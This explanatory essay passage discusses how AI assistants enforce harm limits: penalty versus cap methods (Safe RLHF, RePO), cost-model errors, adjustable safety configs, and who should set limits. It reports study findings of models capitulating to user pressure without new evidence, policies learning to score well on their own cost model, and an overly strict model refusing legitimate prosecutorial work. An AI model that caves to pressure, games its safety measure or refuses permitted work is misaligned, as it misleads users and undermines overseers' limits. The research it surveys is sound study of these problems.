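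Personal rewards could make this worse. In the example above, suppose 20% of requests come from people like the second user and the rest from people like the first. If the policy gives A to the smaller group and B to everyone else, the average harm cost is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, exactly at the cap. Ignoring the KL penalty, this is also the best policy under an average cap, because the second user gains 5 points from A and the first gains only 2. The policy uses all the room under the cap to give the harmful reply to the people who most want it. Safe RLHF used one helpfulness score for everybody, so its experiments couldn't show this effect.

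Peng and colleagues changed the penalty so that it ignores costs below zero:

r(x, y) − λ · max(c(x, y), 0)

With a method called RePO, a very safe reply to one request does not offset an unsafe reply to another. The table shows the share of replies that each judge considered safe when RePO and Safe RLHF were tested on two small models.

| Model and method | Cost model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 44.0% | 23.7% |
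| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% |

After Safe RLHF, Llama's average cost was −6.92, well within the limit, yet the cost model rated 23% of Llama's replies unsafe. RePO reduced that to less than 9%. But RePO still enforces safety through a penalty, and the researchers capped the penalty's weight, λ, to keep training under control, so a strong enough preference could outweigh it.

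Other researchers have tried to provide stronger guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets even the average limit, and proposes a method that does so with a stated probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit. It too controls only the average, because a constraint on every possible reply was expected to make training brittle.

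A developer can enforce a cap on the estimated cost of each reply more easily when the assistant answers than during training. The system writes several candidates, discards those above the cap, and returns the remaining one that best fits the user's preferences. If none is left, it refuses. The user's preferences therefore can't override the cap. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also works at this stage without changing the model's weights, but it balances reward against cost instead of discarding replies.

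### A cap is only as good as the measure of harm

If the cost model mistakenly gives reply A a harm cost of 0.15, A passes the cap and both users get it. Such mistakes are common. Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on data from all three rounds, and it correctly classified 85.8% of test replies as safe or unsafe, so it was wrong about one in seven. Training or selection can make these errors matter more, because harmful replies get through when users like them and the cost model underestimates their harm.

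This may partly explain the gap between the two judges in the table above. Peng and colleagues used the same cost model to train the policies and to score them, so the policies could learn to score well on that model without GPT-4 rating them as equally safe. The two judges also saw different prompts, which accounts for some of the gap.

Some harm depends on the user, so a shared limit sometimes needs a harm score specific to each user. A detailed fasting protocol might score 0.1 for the athlete and 0.8 for the person in recovery. With a cap of 0.2 for both, only the athlete should get it. The model that assigns these scores would need facts that bear on danger, such as a medical condition, but it shouldn't be given the user's preferences. Separating the two kinds of information is difficult in practice, since even memories of a hobby can make a model more likely to answer a harmful request.

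### Safety settings in plain language

Limits can also legitimately differ between settings. A studio that makes war games needs descriptions of violence that would be out of place in a homework app. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained a model to follow a *safety config*, a description in the system prompt of what the model may and may not produce. The config for a game studio, for instance, permits blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs.

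Ordinary users don't write these configs. An authorised person, such as a safety expert at the studio, submits one to the model's provider, who reviews it and changes it if necessary. The provider then supplies a version of the model with the approved config built in. The researchers say end users should never have direct access to the adjustable model, because they could give it a dangerous config.

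The simplest approach is to put the config in an ordinary model's prompt, perhaps with sample replies. Zhang and colleagues tried this first. Adding examples helped a little, but the benefit levelled off at around 15, and GPT-4o mini followed configs slightly less well with five examples than with none. The standard version of Llama 3.1 8B stayed too strict, and refused to help a public prosecutor consider why all the victims in a case were male college students of colour. A version with only supervised fine-tuning was too loose. Given a config that ruled out alcohol for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, it wrote a story about a cosy bar serving beer and wine. Good examples also take a lot of work to write for each config, and they make every request longer.

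The researchers therefore built training data in which the same request is acceptable under one config and unacceptable under another:

1. They took about 40,000 safe and risky prompts from two public datasets and sorted the risks into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations.
2. They paired each prompt with four configs. Some permitted all the risks in the prompt, some permitted only part of them, and some permitted none.
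3. GPT-4o and a copy of it with most of its refusals trained away wrote several replies to each pair. A judging model recorded which risks each reply contained and whether it answered the request.
4. Each reply received error points: a few for a permitted risk, more for failing to answer, and most for a forbidden risk. The preferred reply in each comparison had no forbidden risk and fewer error points than the rejected one.

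This produced 122,000 comparisons, which were used for supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The scoring trains the model to refuse rather than violate the config, but to answer when the config permits it.

To test the result, they gave each reply a helpfulness score, h, from 0 to 1, and a safety score, f, which is 1 if the reply follows the config and −1 if it doesn't. The overall score is the average of h · f. A refusal scores 0. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on a large automatic test. The last column covers configs involving weapons, drugs or sexual content, which the researchers had left out of training.

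| Version | Helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe | Score | Score, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, five examples in prompt | 28.6% | 1.8% | 0.217 | 0.141 |
| New method, supervised stage only | 47.5% | 17.2% | 0.238 | 0.189 |
| New method, both stages | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.408 | 0.293 |
| Both stages, then a filter | 45.5% | 3.0% | 0.368 | 0.274 |

The full method produced far more useful replies than putting examples in the prompt, but also more unsafe ones. DPO was essential because the supervised stage alone made the model helpful whether or not the config allowed it. GPT-4o had the same problem. The researchers could train it only with the supervised stage, and its helpful but unsafe replies rose from 0.8% to 13.3%.

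For the filter in the last row, the model checked its own replies and replaced any that seemed unsafe with a refusal. This removed 2.2 points of unsafe replies but also 6.5 points of good ones. A perfect filter would have raised the score to 0.454, which shows roughly how much a better measure of harm could improve it.

The second test, CoSApien, is smaller but closer to real use. Specialists in attacking models wrote five configs based on realistic applications, with 40 prompts for each. The prompts request permitted content, forbidden content, or both at once. People judged the replies. The new method was helpful and safe on 77.0% of prompts and helpful but unsafe on 8.0%. The supervised-only Llama with five examples scored 64.5% and 23.5%. The new method erred most often when only part of a request was permitted.

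The overall score treats harm as a penalty that good replies can offset, so it doesn't measure whether a model stays within a firm limit. On CoSApien, the new method scored 0.597, and the supervised-only Llama scored 0.580 when human judges removed all its unsafe replies. The new method ranks higher, although it broke the config on about 16 of the 200 prompts, because it gave more good replies. A developer who wanted a firm limit would prefer the filtered Llama, if such a perfect filter existed.

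Training for adjustable safety did little harm to general capability or standard safety. Llama's average on four general capability tests fell from 75.2 to 74.3, and its average on standard safety tests stayed at 98.7. All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow a config well without special training. A developer could check this quickly with CoSApien because it is small.

These configs belong to organisations, but the idea could extend to individuals if the review process were different. A provider can accept a user's request for a stricter limit, such as a ban on calorie counts, without checking it. Requests for looser limits do need checking, and a provider with millions of users couldn't have staff read each one.

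### Fixed rules, adjustable defaults and access tiers

The leading developers already combine limits with choice in their written rules. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both put fixed rules above adjustable defaults. In Anthropic's constitution, no instruction can override a short list of hard constraints. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can adjust its default behaviours within Anthropic's limits and decide how much their users can change.

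The constitution's hard constraints are caps in the sense used here, because they limit what Claude may do regardless of the benefits of crossing them. For most other decisions about harm, the constitution has Claude weigh harms against benefits, which works more like a penalty. The trained model follows both kinds of rule less consistently than the constitution prescribes.

Developers can also set different limits for different groups of users. In 2026 Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. In the notation above, each class of users, k, gets its own cap, τₖ. This can help when a whole group, such as security researchers, has a good reason to need riskier material. But everyone in a class gets the same cap, so the athlete and the person in recovery have the same limit if both have ordinary accounts. Set this way, the limits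 also don't reflect whether either of them likes blunt answers.

### Who should set the limit?

Most people in this debate want some behaviour to be fixed and some to be adjustable, but they disagree about where the boundary lies and who may move it. In 2023 Hannah Rose Kirk, who later led the PRISM study, and others proposed three tiers of control over personalisation. National or international authorities would set restrictions that neither organisations nor users could change, organisations would add their own, and users would choose within both. Users can challenge a law through politics or the courts, but may have no remedy against a company's rule except to use another product.

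Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, makes the strongest case for serving individual preferences. She argues that any way of combining preferences favours someone, and that people in the minority on several dimensions get an assistant that suits them badly on all of them. She calls personalisation a *Pareto improvement*, a change that helps some people and harms nobody. That holds only if the system infers its users' preferences correctly. If it misjudges someone with majority tastes, that person is worse off than with the shared default.

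Gârbacea sorts behaviour into three groups. Style, tone, length and level of expertise can be personalised. Personalisation requires safeguards when it involves value-laden topics or vulnerable users. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the handling of content that harms third parties must be the same for everyone. Her test is whether a behaviour mainly affects the user or also affects other people.

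The test works well for bomb instructions and bullet points, but fasting advice is harder to classify. The danger is mainly to the person who asks, so by that test the advice looks adjustable, but elsewhere in the paper she lists content that could harm users as something that must stay universal. A developer could reasonably read her framework either way.

Gârbacea's proposals for contesting decisions are most specific about the user's own profile, which she says people should be able to see, correct, delete, override and opt out of. She also asks for open deliberation about the universal limits and procedures that people can challenge, as in a legal system, but doesn't say which body would run them. The athlete could therefore correct a profile that wrongly lists an eating disorder, but would have no obvious place to argue that the general rule on fasting is too strict.

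Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, start from the opposite worry, that many real preferences don't deserve to be served. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A system that followed local opinion would endorse such punishment in some countries. People also say they want accurate, honest assistants but often reward flattery when they rate replies.

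Kazeev and Phan propose a non-negotiable floor with the same structure as a cap. The assistant solves the user's problem as competently as it can within constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and they insist that nothing justifies an exception. A system that aimed only at good outcomes might learn to exaggerate a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. The floor forbids this even if the patients end up healthier. When no useful reply meets every constraint, the assistant refuses.

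Shared limits leave plenty of room for variety. An assistant should adapt its language and conventions to the user, and also its advice where reasonable people differ, for example over individualism and collectivism. It should decline to adapt to a user's value only if an external standard, such as the facts, settles the matter, or if serving that value would break one of the limits.

The shared limit is less firm than it sounds, because commercial pressure helps to set it. Kazeev and Phan accept that an assistant that refused to write any sales pitch would lose its users, so they let it write a persuasive one as long as it doesn't invent a testimonial. They describe the strictness of enforcement as a compromise with what people will use, which may be sensible.

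The floor also doesn't directly cover the fasting question. A detailed fasting protocol can be accurate, honest and legal but still dangerous for the person in recovery. Kazeev and Phan say that separate safety limits on lawful but harmful replies would remain, and competence might also rule out the protocol if the assistant considers the person's health. But they generally define success by the user's own goal, which for this user on a bad evening is to fast.

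Kazeev and Phan are more concrete than Gârbacea about how the public could challenge the rules. Developers would publish each version of the floor with reasons, and affected communities, researchers and regulators could object. They think no new institution is needed because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. This gives organised groups some influence, but an individual user can't contest a rule through a benchmark. They admit that their choice of standards comes from a particular tradition, which makes it more important that people have a real way to object.

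### Objecting in the conversation

Most users who disagree with a limit will argue with the assistant. If it gives in to anyone who insists, the limit applies only to people who accept a refusal. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) tested how two models respond to this kind of pressure. In each of 198 conversations, a user made a claim about a contested matter, then insisted on it or expressed displeasure without offering new evidence.

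Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2% of conversations. Annotators found good reasons for the change in only 18.4% of its revisions and judged 49.1% to be plain capitulation. On a subset of 100 conversations, GPT-4o moved towards the user's view in 81.4% of conversations, and 62.3% of its revisions were capitulation. The coding rules counted unclear cases as capitulation, so the true share may be lower. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, and moving towards those could be an improvement. Both models are old. The conversations were about opinions and advice, so they are only indirect evidence about requests that break a safety limit.

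Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to change their position when given reasons, but not when merely pressured. This would let the athlete contest a refusal by explaining that they train with a coach, but not by repeating the question. But someone has to decide what counts as a reason. The researchers acknowledge that a standard that accepts only peer-reviewed evidence would exclude people who argue from lived experience or an Indigenous tradition of knowledge. An assistant also can't check most of what users tell it, and the person in recovery could claim to have a coach too.

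Settings outside the conversation avoid some of these difficulties. A user could tighten a personal limit immediately but would have to wait a day for a looser one to take effect. The delay would be a minor inconvenience for the athlete, and would give the person in recovery time to change their mind.
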